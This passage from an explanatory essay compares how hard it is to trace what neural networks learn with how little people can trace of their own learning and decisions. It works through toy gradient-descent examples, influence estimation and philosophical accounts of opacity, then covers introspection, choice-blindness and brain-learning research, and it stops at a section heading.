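# Opaque learning in neural networks and in people, and whether it matters for trust

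## What is it about a neural network's learning that cannot be traced?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by running the program on examples and changing each number slightly whenever the output is wrong. These networks recognise faces, translate languages and produce chatbot replies. Their developers can write down every step of the training procedure and save every number it produces, but they cannot say in full what a network has learned, which examples it learned from, or how it arrives at a given answer.

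A system is called opaque when the people who need to follow how it works cannot, even if they can inspect every part. To trace a piece of behaviour is to follow it back to its causes. Hardly anyone can do that for their own abilities either, so some philosophers conclude that holding opacity against machines is a double standard. Whether they are right depends on what exactly cannot be traced in a machine, and even a very small network shows part of this.

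### Weights, activations and training

A neural network consists of layers of calculating units called neurons. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes each neuron as taking in numbers, transforming them using its weights and passing the result to the next layer. Usually, the neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Everything the network learns in training is stored in the weights, which then stay fixed. The numbers the neurons compute while turning an input into an output are called activations, and they are different for every input. A network that labels photographs uses the same weights for a cat and for a bus, but produces different activations.

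Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, the procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and computes the loss, a single number for the size of the error. It then uses calculus to find the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The developers choose the learning rate, a number that scales the step. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one).

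### A network with one weight

Take the smallest possible network, with one input x, one weight w and the output y = wx. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(wx − t)², where t is the right answer. The gradient of that loss is (wx − t)x, so each training step replaces w with

w − 0.1 × (wx − t) × x.

The two training examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2), where the first number is the input and the second is the answer. No single weight w fits both, because the first example needs w = 2 and the second needs w = 1.

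If the network trains on (1, 2) first, the output is 0, the error is −2, the gradient is −2, and w rises from 0 to 0.20. For (2, 2), the output is then 0.40, the error is −1.60, the gradient is −3.20, and w rises by 0.32 to 0.52. In the reverse order, the network is untrained when it processes (2, 2), so the error is −2, the gradient is −4, and w rises to 0.40. Then (1, 2) produces an error of −1.60 and a gradient of −1.60, and w ends at 0.56 instead of 0.52.

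| Order of training | Step due to (1, 2) | Step due to (2, 2) | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), then (2, 2) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| (2, 2), then (1, 2) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

This record contains every number that ever existed in the network, but how much (1, 2) contributed to the learning still depends on the order. It contributed 0.20 in one run and 0.16 in the other.

Asking instead what would have happened without the example does not help much. Without (1, 2), the first run ends with a weight of 0.40 instead of 0.52. That is a difference of 0.12, although the example's own step was 0.20. The other 0.08 is offset by the later step, because (1, 2) had already reduced the error and so (2, 2) moved the weight by 0.32 instead of 0.40. The figures 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12 are all correct answers to slightly different questions.

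Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) consider a general version of the last question in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They ask how the loss on a test case would change if an example were removed from the exact step at which it entered a particular training run. Their approximation takes the weight change the example caused and multiplies it by a factor for every later step. Each factor is one minus the learning rate times the curvature of the loss at that step. In the toy network, the curvature for (2, 2) is 2² = 4, so the factor is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and 0.20 × 0.6 gives the 0.12 found above.

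Wang and colleagues also state an exception. The order of the examples stops mattering when the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl) and training runs until it settles at the bottom. The toy network has such a loss. With many passes over both examples and a learning rate that shrinks gradually to zero, w settles at 1.2 whichever example comes first, and at 1.0 if (1, 2) is absent. Large networks meet neither condition, because their loss has many valleys and a large language model often sees each piece of text only once.

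### Billions of weights, trillions of words

The same dependence holds at scale. Training on batch A and then batch B leaves the weights in a different state from training on B and then A, which LeDoux (2026) treats as well known in *The Order Is The Message*. LeDoux also puts the training text of a leading model in the trillions of tokens. The toy example had only two steps, but training such a model takes an enormous number, and each step shifts the starting point for all the later ones.

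A record of every example's gradient is hard to store. Each gradient contains one number per weight, so it is as large as the model, and Wang and colleagues estimate that storing them all would mean keeping millions of vectors of that size. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, a million gradients would fill two petabytes. A developer could instead keep the starting weights, the data and its order, and recompute the rest on demand, but the recomputation would have to be very exact. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that early in training even an extremely small disturbance reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though this effect fades quickly as training goes on.

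Some general patterns hold from one training run to the next, even when the starting weights and the order of the data change. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on models with 300 million weights, five for each condition. Changing only the order of the data made the final loss vary with a standard deviation of about 0.007, and changing only the starting weights gave nearly the same figure. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of small language models, each with new starting weights and a new data order, and found that training mostly unfolded in the same way, apart from a few outlying runs.

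The details of what a network learns vary more between training runs than the broad pattern does. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token-by-token predictions of models that differed only in their random seed. The predictions of larger models converged again late in training, while those of smaller models never did, and agreement was better on frequent words than on rare ones. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined which kinds of text contributed most and least as training progressed. The broad pattern repeated across runs, except in one run that went wrong, and data order seemed to add somewhat more variation than starting weights did. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not apply to the largest ones. They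 suggest that the kinds of text that matter most may be fairly stable across runs, while the effect of a particular sentence is not.

A single sentence's influence also depends on the rest of the training data. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early document about quantum computing. Its influence on the final model shrinks if many similar documents follow, because they could teach the same things, but lasts if few do. In a model with 410 million weights, they found that influence was high very briefly at the start of training, then low for a long stretch, and rose gradually towards the end.

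### Four things to trace

"Tracing what a network learned" covers at least four separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. The tasks are easy to tell apart in the toy network under its first order of training.

| What one may want to trace | The question | In the one-weight network |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Which training examples gave rise to the ability? | (1, 2) and (2, 2) |
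| Formation | Through what sequence of changes did training build it? | 0 → 0.20 → 0.52 |
| Stored form | How do the finished weights hold it? | w = 0.52 |
| Use in one answer | What steps led from this input to this output? | For the input 3: 0.52 × 3 = 1.56 |

Even here, the stored form is not enough to identify the source, because a single example, (1, 5.2), would also have taken the weight from 0 to 0.52 in one step. The source can also be clear when the formation is not. Influence functions, a standard tool for estimating which examples mattered, give two identical examples the same score wherever they came in training.

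For a model that translates French, every cell in the right-hand column is a research problem. The source may be millions of sentences, some of them not in French. What the model learned is stored as some pattern across billions of weights that it also uses for arithmetic and cooking. Tracing a single translation means following all the activations it involves.

A trained network does retain some of its history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) further trained a language model with about a billion weights on six sets of facts, one after another, about people referred to by made-up names. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. On names not used to fit it, the probe distinguished those in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After 30 further passes over all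 six sets mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63%. The model therefore holds a faint trace of when it was trained on a subject, but this is not enough to tell what effect any one example had.

Philosophers have divided opacity into fewer kinds. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes two such divisions. Boge separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it learns. Søgaard separates opacity about why training gave the weights their values from opacity about why a given input leads to a given output. Søgaard's first category doesn't distinguish source from formation, although the toy network showed that one can be opaque when the other isn't.

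### What opacity means

The best-known classification comes from Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), which sorts opacity by its cause. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people affected may lack the expertise to read it, or the system may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Disclosure ends secrecy, and education or a competent adviser makes up for missing expertise, but neither solves the problem of scale. A network can therefore still be opaque when its weights are public and its readers are all experts. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself, and treats opacity from scale as a variant of an older idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys.

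In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly, the ones that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Opacity on this definition is a relation between a process and a person. Humphreys's use of the term therefore avoids an ambiguity that Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds in the wider debate, where "opacity" sometimes means a property of the system and sometimes the situation of the people who face it.

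The definition does not settle what counts as "relevant". Humphreys concedes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds trivial. If the relevant elements of a network's answer are its individual multiplications, large networks are essentially opaque to humans and will remain so. A model with a billion weights performs about a billion multiplications per token, and a person doing one every second would need more than thirty years for a single token. But a much shorter account of what the multiplications accomplish may be enough.

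Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise and distinguishes three things skilled users could know about a system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system as a whole carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program actually ran on one occasion, with its particular hardware and data. Any of them can be present without the others. In the one-weight network, for example, the algorithm and the code are the same in both orders, and only a fact about the run explains why one order ends at 0.52 and the other at 0.56.

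Creel also points out that a learning system involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. For neural networks the first is known, and for the one-weight network it fits on a single line. Given the weights and an input, one can trace every neuron's response through to the final answer, at least in smaller networks. One would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the learned algorithm lacks functional transparency. This is an objection to treating opacity as a matter of speed or hidden steps, because a reader with a printout of every step and enough time to read it all might still not understand the network.

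In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies the inner workings of vision models, prefers the phrase "glass box" to "black box" because all the weights are visible: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Humphreys quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg about a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find turbulence or temperature in it without already having those concepts.

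Physicists did have them, which makes the comparison uncomfortable. Wetzel and colleagues rate linear regression, which includes y = wx, at five out of five for interpretability, and neural networks at one. Both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. The large network lacks a short description at the level above the arithmetic, and Fel's "yet" is a bet that one exists. One reason to doubt this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network spreads many unrelated features over the same neurons. Wetzel and colleagues also warn that a person might learn exactly which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit does in tracking them, and still find that the features make no sense to humans.

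## How much can people trace of their own learning and decisions?

The same four questions apply to a person who speaks French: where she learned the word for cheese, how her French developed, what form that knowledge takes now, and what happened in her head when she last translated a sentence. Psychologists have studied all four, mostly in separate lines of research and with very different tasks. People are bad at answering the first three. The evidence is mixed on whether they can answer the fourth, which is about the steps behind a single decision, and psychologists still disagree about it.

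### Knowledge without a memory of learning it

Most adults remember almost nothing from before the age of about three, which psychologists call childhood amnesia. Yet by that age they had learned to walk, speak and recognise their family, and they kept those abilities. People often forget how they learned things later in life too. Someone may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have no idea whether they learned it from a teacher, a quiz or an atlas.

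Even people who name a source are often inferring it. Research on source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from, suggests that memories don't come with a reliable label of origin. People rely on clues such as vividness and familiarity, which can mislead them. In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (1989), Larry Jacoby and colleagues had people read a list of nonfamous names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. A day later, the participants were more likely to mistake these names for famous ones than nonfamous names they had not read, because the names on the list felt familiar and they had forgotten why.

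People can also remember a source and still fail to connect it with its effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, had 81 students memorise pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, among other things, a detergent. Memorising eight such pairs raised the average share of expected answers (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. When asked why they gave their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

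Those answers may have been right. About 10% of students gave the expected answer without having seen the relevant pair, so roughly half of the expected answers probably owed nothing to the pairs. The experimenters could show that the pairs influenced the group, but not which students they influenced. When asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. For some answers, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected, and for others no students reported one.

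People can forget where a belief came from and still know how they used it in a decision. In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review, Newell and Shanks (2014) give the example of someone who orders spinach because she believes it is healthy. She believes this because her mother once told her that it was a good source of iron, but she has forgotten the conversation. She can still give the correct reason for her order.

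### Changes that people do not notice

A developer can save copies of a network's weights during training and compare them later. People have no such copies, and they seem to reconstruct their past opinions from their current ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973), who surveyed high-school students on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One to two weeks later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in groups of three. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, argued persistently for the other side, and most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it.

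The experimenters then asked everyone what they had originally thought, and warned that they would check the answers against the first survey. Students in a control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. On average, the former supporters of busing remembered having been against it, and even more strongly than the original opponents remembered being. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

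The control group makes ordinary forgetting an unlikely explanation. But the experiment covers only shifts of opinion under social pressure, and people do notice some other changes in themselves. A violinist can know that she plays better than she did last year without knowing the sequence of small adjustments that improved her playing.

Sudden insights are also hard to trace. The mathematician Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, and that nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to it. Nisbett and Wilson quote several such reports from mathematicians and writers, but concede that this part of their evidence is mostly anecdotal.

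### Skills that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

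The rule may only describe what cyclists' riding achieves, rather than something they know unconsciously. The same doubt applies to the best-known laboratory experiments on tacit knowledge. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. He then told them that there were rules, but not what they were, and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. In experiments of this type, people typically sort about 60 to 70% of the strings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet they can state few of the rules. Reber called this implicit learning and concluded that people had absorbed the structure of the grammar without being aware of it.

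A participant could do well without learning the grammar, as a much simpler one shows. Suppose that every string starts with T, continues with any number of Ps (or none), and ends in VS or XVS. TVS, TPPVS and TPXVS all follow these rules. A participant who has noticed only that the strings end in VS will correctly accept TPPPVS and correctly reject TPPSV, but will wrongly accept TVPVS. She will probably beat chance without having learned the grammar, consciously or unconsciously.

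Newell and Shanks cite several studies in which small rules of this kind, or the resemblance of a new string to memorised ones, often explained people's performance better than the full grammar did. Participants who are asked for the full grammar may therefore never have learned it. This is a strong objection to the claim that an unconscious grammar guides their answers. But it does not make the stored form of their knowledge easier to trace, because psychologists needed many further experiments to find out whether people had stored rules, fragments or whole strings.

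Professionals can also find it hard to state what they rely on. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers who selected stocks using eight factors. The researchers calculated from these selections how much weight each broker had given each factor, then compared those weights with the brokers' own estimates. The calculated and estimated weights correlated at only 0.34, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. People in studies like this one tend to overstate how much they rely on minor factors and understate how much they rely on major ones.

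Family doctors did better when researchers asked them to recognise how they made decisions. The doctors first made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts. One showed how heavily that doctor had relied on each fact, and the others showed the same for 11 colleagues. The doctors picked the three charts that seemed closest to their own way of deciding. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Many doctors could evidently recognise a pattern of judgement that they might not have been able to describe.

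The method can also make people look more ignorant than they are. Overweight patients often have high blood pressure, so a doctor may treat either one as a sign of the same problem. If researchers invent patients in whom the two vary independently, their calculation will show that the doctor relies moderately on each, and the doctor's honest statement that both matter a great deal will look mistaken. But this effect cannot fully explain why people seem to misjudge what they rely on. In two earlier studies that used the same kind of recognition test, formulas fitted to people's past judgements almost always predicted their other judgements better than their stated priorities did.

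### Explaining a single choice

Nisbett and Wilson were mainly interested in the last of the four questions, what led to a particular response. In their most famous experiment, which they presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked about it directly.

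Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice do not usually observe what caused it. They pick a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

Newell and Shanks suggest that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and switched their preference whenever the current pair seemed no worse than the one before. Because the pairs were identical, this rule would always lead to the right-most one. Shoppers who cited quality would then be describing their rule accurately, and position would matter only because it set the order of inspection. Similarly, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is not unconsciously influenced by its being Thursday. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process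 with the process itself.

This is a fair reply, but it depends on a rule that nobody asked the shoppers about. The shoppers were also still wrong to believe that one of four identical pairs was better than the others. And a shopkeeper couldn't learn from their explanations why the stockings on the right sold so well.

In an experiment published in 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even when questioned persistently about how they had found it.

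Before this hint, some participants had watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that spatial reasoning may be especially hard to put into words. That might explain why participants didn't mention the real hint, but not why they credited the useless one.

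People made a similar error when judging others. Nisbett and Wilson made two films of the same teacher, who spoke English with a European accent and was warm in one film and cold in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, although the experiment showed that their dislike had made the traits seem irritating.

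This evidence does not show how often people explain themselves wrongly in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also accept that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Their own experiments mostly tested brief, low-stakes judgements about clothes, people, stories and films.

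### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking experiment compares how often people chose each pair, so it cannot prove that any particular shopper gave a false reason. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to catch individuals giving false reasons. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as a way of continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work.

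Johansson and colleagues showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. Including swaps they said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited viewing time noticed more swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but they still missed most of them. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

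Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had rejected, such as its dark hair when they had picked a blonde. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not cause one's action. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be just as emotional, detailed and confident as explanations of real choices.

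Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also confabulate about their real choices. The experiment is consistent with this but does not establish it, because a listener could not have used confidence or detail to tell a genuine reason from an invented one. Some participants had evidently kept some memory of their original reasons, because they said things that fitted only the face they had first chosen, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them.

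Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment gave evidence against the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too polite or too nervous to say so. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, had supermarket shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched the samples before the shoppers tried their favourite again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

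People also tend to stick with the choice they were led to defend. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had participants choose between the same faces again, and those who had been given the face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it the second time. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) gave people false feedback about the political positions they had just taken. Many accepted the opposite view as their own and argued for it, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

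One explanation is that giving a reason commits people to acting on it. In *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg (2020) likewise identifies confabulated reasoning as an important part of attitude change. A reason that was false when first given may therefore become a true account of the person's later choices.

Most of these experiments concern matters of taste, where there is no right answer and the choice has few consequences. The political ones show that the effect extends to serious subjects. But answering a survey question is very different from making a diagnosis or a legal ruling, where a doctor or judge weighs evidence and may have to defend the result to a hostile expert.

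### When people's reports are accurate

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the accuracy of people's reports on their own thinking depends on what they are asked and when. People can accurately report what they are thinking at that moment, for instance by talking aloud while they work on a puzzle, and they are fairly accurate about a short task they have just finished. They become unreliable when asked about something they never paid attention to, or when they have to work out the causes of their own behaviour. Many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this kind.

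Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a fair test of whether people are aware of an influence. The test should be reliable, so that a wish to please the experimenter does not affect the results. It should cover only information relevant to the decision. It should take place during the decision or immediately after it, and it should be sensitive, with the same reminders available that people had when they decided. The stocking experiment arguably fails on relevance, and studies in which people rate how much they relied on different clues only after many judgements fail on immediacy.

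In an experiment that addressed the timing problem, participants learned to predict an outcome from several clues and, after each prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the reliance that the researchers calculated from the predictions. Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influence in the areas of decision making they reviewed. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, agree with the call for better tests but think general scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted.

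*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people know how they make more ordinary choices. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much each attribute had counted and which method they had used, such as looking at only one attribute. The researchers also estimated these things by fitting mathematical models to the choices.

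In the two studies on homes, people's reports of how much weight they gave each attribute had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 with the fitted values. For films, the average correlation was 0.57. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

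These results could still fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory if people had inferred their reasons from their own behaviour. Morris and colleagues therefore showed each participant's choices to another person and paid these observers according to how accurately they described the decision process. The observers did clearly worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Participants apparently knew something about their decisions that the observers did not learn from seeing the choices.

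Some of the accuracy came from very simple strategies. About half the participants in the studies on homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants only lowered the average correlations to 0.75 and 0.82. A more important limit is that participants had help that someone forming a first impression of a stranger doesn't have. The experimenters had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and had laid out the attributes for them.

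Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-reflection and insight did not predict who was accurate. People's belief in their own self-knowledge is therefore a poor guide to whose explanations to trust. Even an accurate participant may know that the kitchen counted twice as much as the garden without knowing how she came to care about kitchens.

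### Quick judgements and reasoning on paper

Some decisions leave a record that does not depend on memory or introspection. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 on paper might write 24 × 30 = 720, then 24 × 6 = 144, and add the two to get 864. If the total is wrong, anyone can check the lines and find the mistake. But the lines do not show how the person recalled the facts used in each step. George Miller, whom Nisbett and Wilson quote, gave the example of recalling one's mother's maiden name. The name appears at once, and people asked how they found it can usually say only that it just came to them.

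A written argument is less informative if its author had already decided. A manager might dislike a job candidate within the first minute, reject him, and then write a page about his lack of experience. Every sentence may be true, and she may sincerely believe that she rejected him for his inexperience. The people who watched the cold teacher were just as sure that his accent had made them dislike him. Writing out her reasons may even strengthen her view, as it seems to have done in the political experiments.

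The multiplication and the manager's page differ in whether the conclusion depended on what was written. If 144 is changed to 154 in the multiplication, the total changes too. Testing the manager's explanation the same way would require knowing whether she would have hired the same man with five more years of experience, which a single decision cannot show. If she has judged hundreds of candidates, her past decisions may show how much experience usually matters to her, just as the doctors' prescriptions showed what mattered to them, but they may still not show what decided this case.

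## How does learning in a neural network differ from learning in a person?

A developer can test how a candidate's experience affects the decision of a neural network that screens job applications. The developer loads the saved weights, changes one line of the application to add five years to the candidate's career, and runs the network again, which takes a minute. Nobody can run the same test on a hiring manager, because she can't be taken back to the moment before the interview.

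Networks and people also differ in how they correct errors, how much experience they need, and what they do with that experience afterwards. Some of these differences affect traceability, others affect how well anyone can predict the learner's mistakes, and some matter little for either.

### Access to networks and brains

A developer can copy a network, pause its training, go back to an earlier version and train the copy on different data. She can also change a single weight and see how the output changes. In the one-weight network described earlier, raising w from 0.52 to 0.53 changes the output for the input 3 from 1.56 to 1.59. She can do the same with any weight in a network of a billion, although most such changes barely affect the output on their own.

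Testing can also change people, as it did in the choice blindness experiments, but it does not change a network whose weights stay fixed.

The MICrONS project has come closest to this kind of access in a mammal's brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents the project's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. The researchers showed videos to a single mouse and recorded the responses of more than 70,000 excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. They then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. According to *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, the images yielded the detailed structure of about 60,000 excitatory neurons and 500 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons influence each other.

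A synapse is roughly the brain's equivalent of a weight. Five hundred million weights at two bytes each fit in a one-gigabyte file, which a developer can copy in seconds. The mouse map took a large team of specialists, and a human brain has a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. Electron microscopy also requires dead tissue, so the map shows the wiring at one moment and there are no earlier versions to compare. Nobody can run that piece of cortex again with one synapse missing.

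*Foundation model of neural activity* offers a partial way around this. The researchers trained an artificial network on the recorded responses, and it could then predict how the mouse's neurons would respond to new kinds of stimulus. Scientists can rerun the network as often as they like, but their findings apply to the mouse only where the network matches it, and the network is also hard to understand.

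Access to a network's weights therefore makes its learning much easier to trace, because researchers can test a proposed cause instead of taking it on trust. They still have to come up with the cause themselves, and outsiders can't test one if the company keeps the weights secret.

### How each connection gets its share of the error

Training a network with several layers requires calculating how much each weight contributed to a mistake, which is called the credit assignment problem. Networks are trained with backpropagation, which does this by starting from the error at the output and working backwards, multiplying by each weight it passes.

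*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a drawback of this method with the example of a bear. When the bear sees a river, it expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has injured an ear. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

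A tiny network shows what backpropagation does instead. Let the input be 1 when the river is in view. Weight u connects the input to one middle neuron, and weights a and b connect that neuron to the outputs for sound and smell, respectively. All three weights start at 1, so both outputs are 1. The correct outputs are 0 for sound and 1 for smell, and the learning rate is 0.1.

The error for sound is 1. The gradient for a is this error times the middle neuron's activation, which is 1. The error passes back through a to reach u, so the gradient for u is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. The error for smell is 0, so b does not change. After one step, u and a are both 0.9, the output for sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the output for smell has dropped to 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. The output for smell was correct before training, and training made it worse because both outputs depend on u.

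Brains probably don't use exact backpropagation, which sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with precisely matching strengths. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) weakened this objection by showing that networks can learn even when the errors travel back through random weights instead of matching ones. Another proposal is that feedback connections change the activity of neurons, and that synapses use the differences in activity as a rough estimate of the error.

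Song and colleagues propose a different principle, prospective configuration, in which the neurons' activity changes before the weights do. In the bear's network, the outputs are held at the right answers, 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and the middle neuron settles at the value that minimizes the sum of its squared mismatches with everything connected to it. Matching the input would require a value of 1, matching the sound 0 and matching the smell 1, so the neuron settles at their average, 2/3. Each weight then moves a little to reduce the mismatch at its own connection. With the same learning rate, u falls to 0.967 and a to 0.956, while b rises to 1.022, which makes up for part of the fall in u.

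| | Output for sound | Output for smell |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one step of prospective configuration | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Right answer | 0 | 1 |

Backpropagation reduced the sound more in one step than prospective configuration did, but it also reduced the smell by about half as much as the sound. Prospective configuration reduced the smell by less than a sixth as much as the sound.

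In larger simulations, Song and colleagues found the same reduction in unwanted side effects, and faster learning when the network updated its weights after each example, as an animal must. They also reproduced the results of earlier experiments on people. In one, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, some participants felt the "blue" push against a red background. This changed how they moved the next time the background was blue, as if they had used the push to work out which situation they were in. A simulated network that learned by prospective configuration behaved the same way, but one that learned by backpropagation did not.

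This evidence is indirect. The theory fits data that already existed, the main simulations of these experiments used very small networks, and nobody observed synapses following the rule. Other researchers still think that the brain approximates backpropagation. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, note that neurons in people, monkeys, mice and birds respond to mismatches between what the animal expected and what happened. They argue that a brain with such error signals would be expected to use them fully, and their model of cortical circuits does so in a way that closely approximates backpropagation. They also note that backpropagation is closely related to predictive coding, the type of model Song and colleagues used. The question is still open, and both camps have made predictions that experiments could test.

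Discovering the brain's learning rule would do little to make human learning traceable, since developers already know the rules their networks use and still have trouble tracing what the networks learn. The choice of rule matters more for predicting errors, because the more a rule disturbs what was already right, the more often correcting one mistake will cause another elsewhere.

### Fifty million words and a trillion

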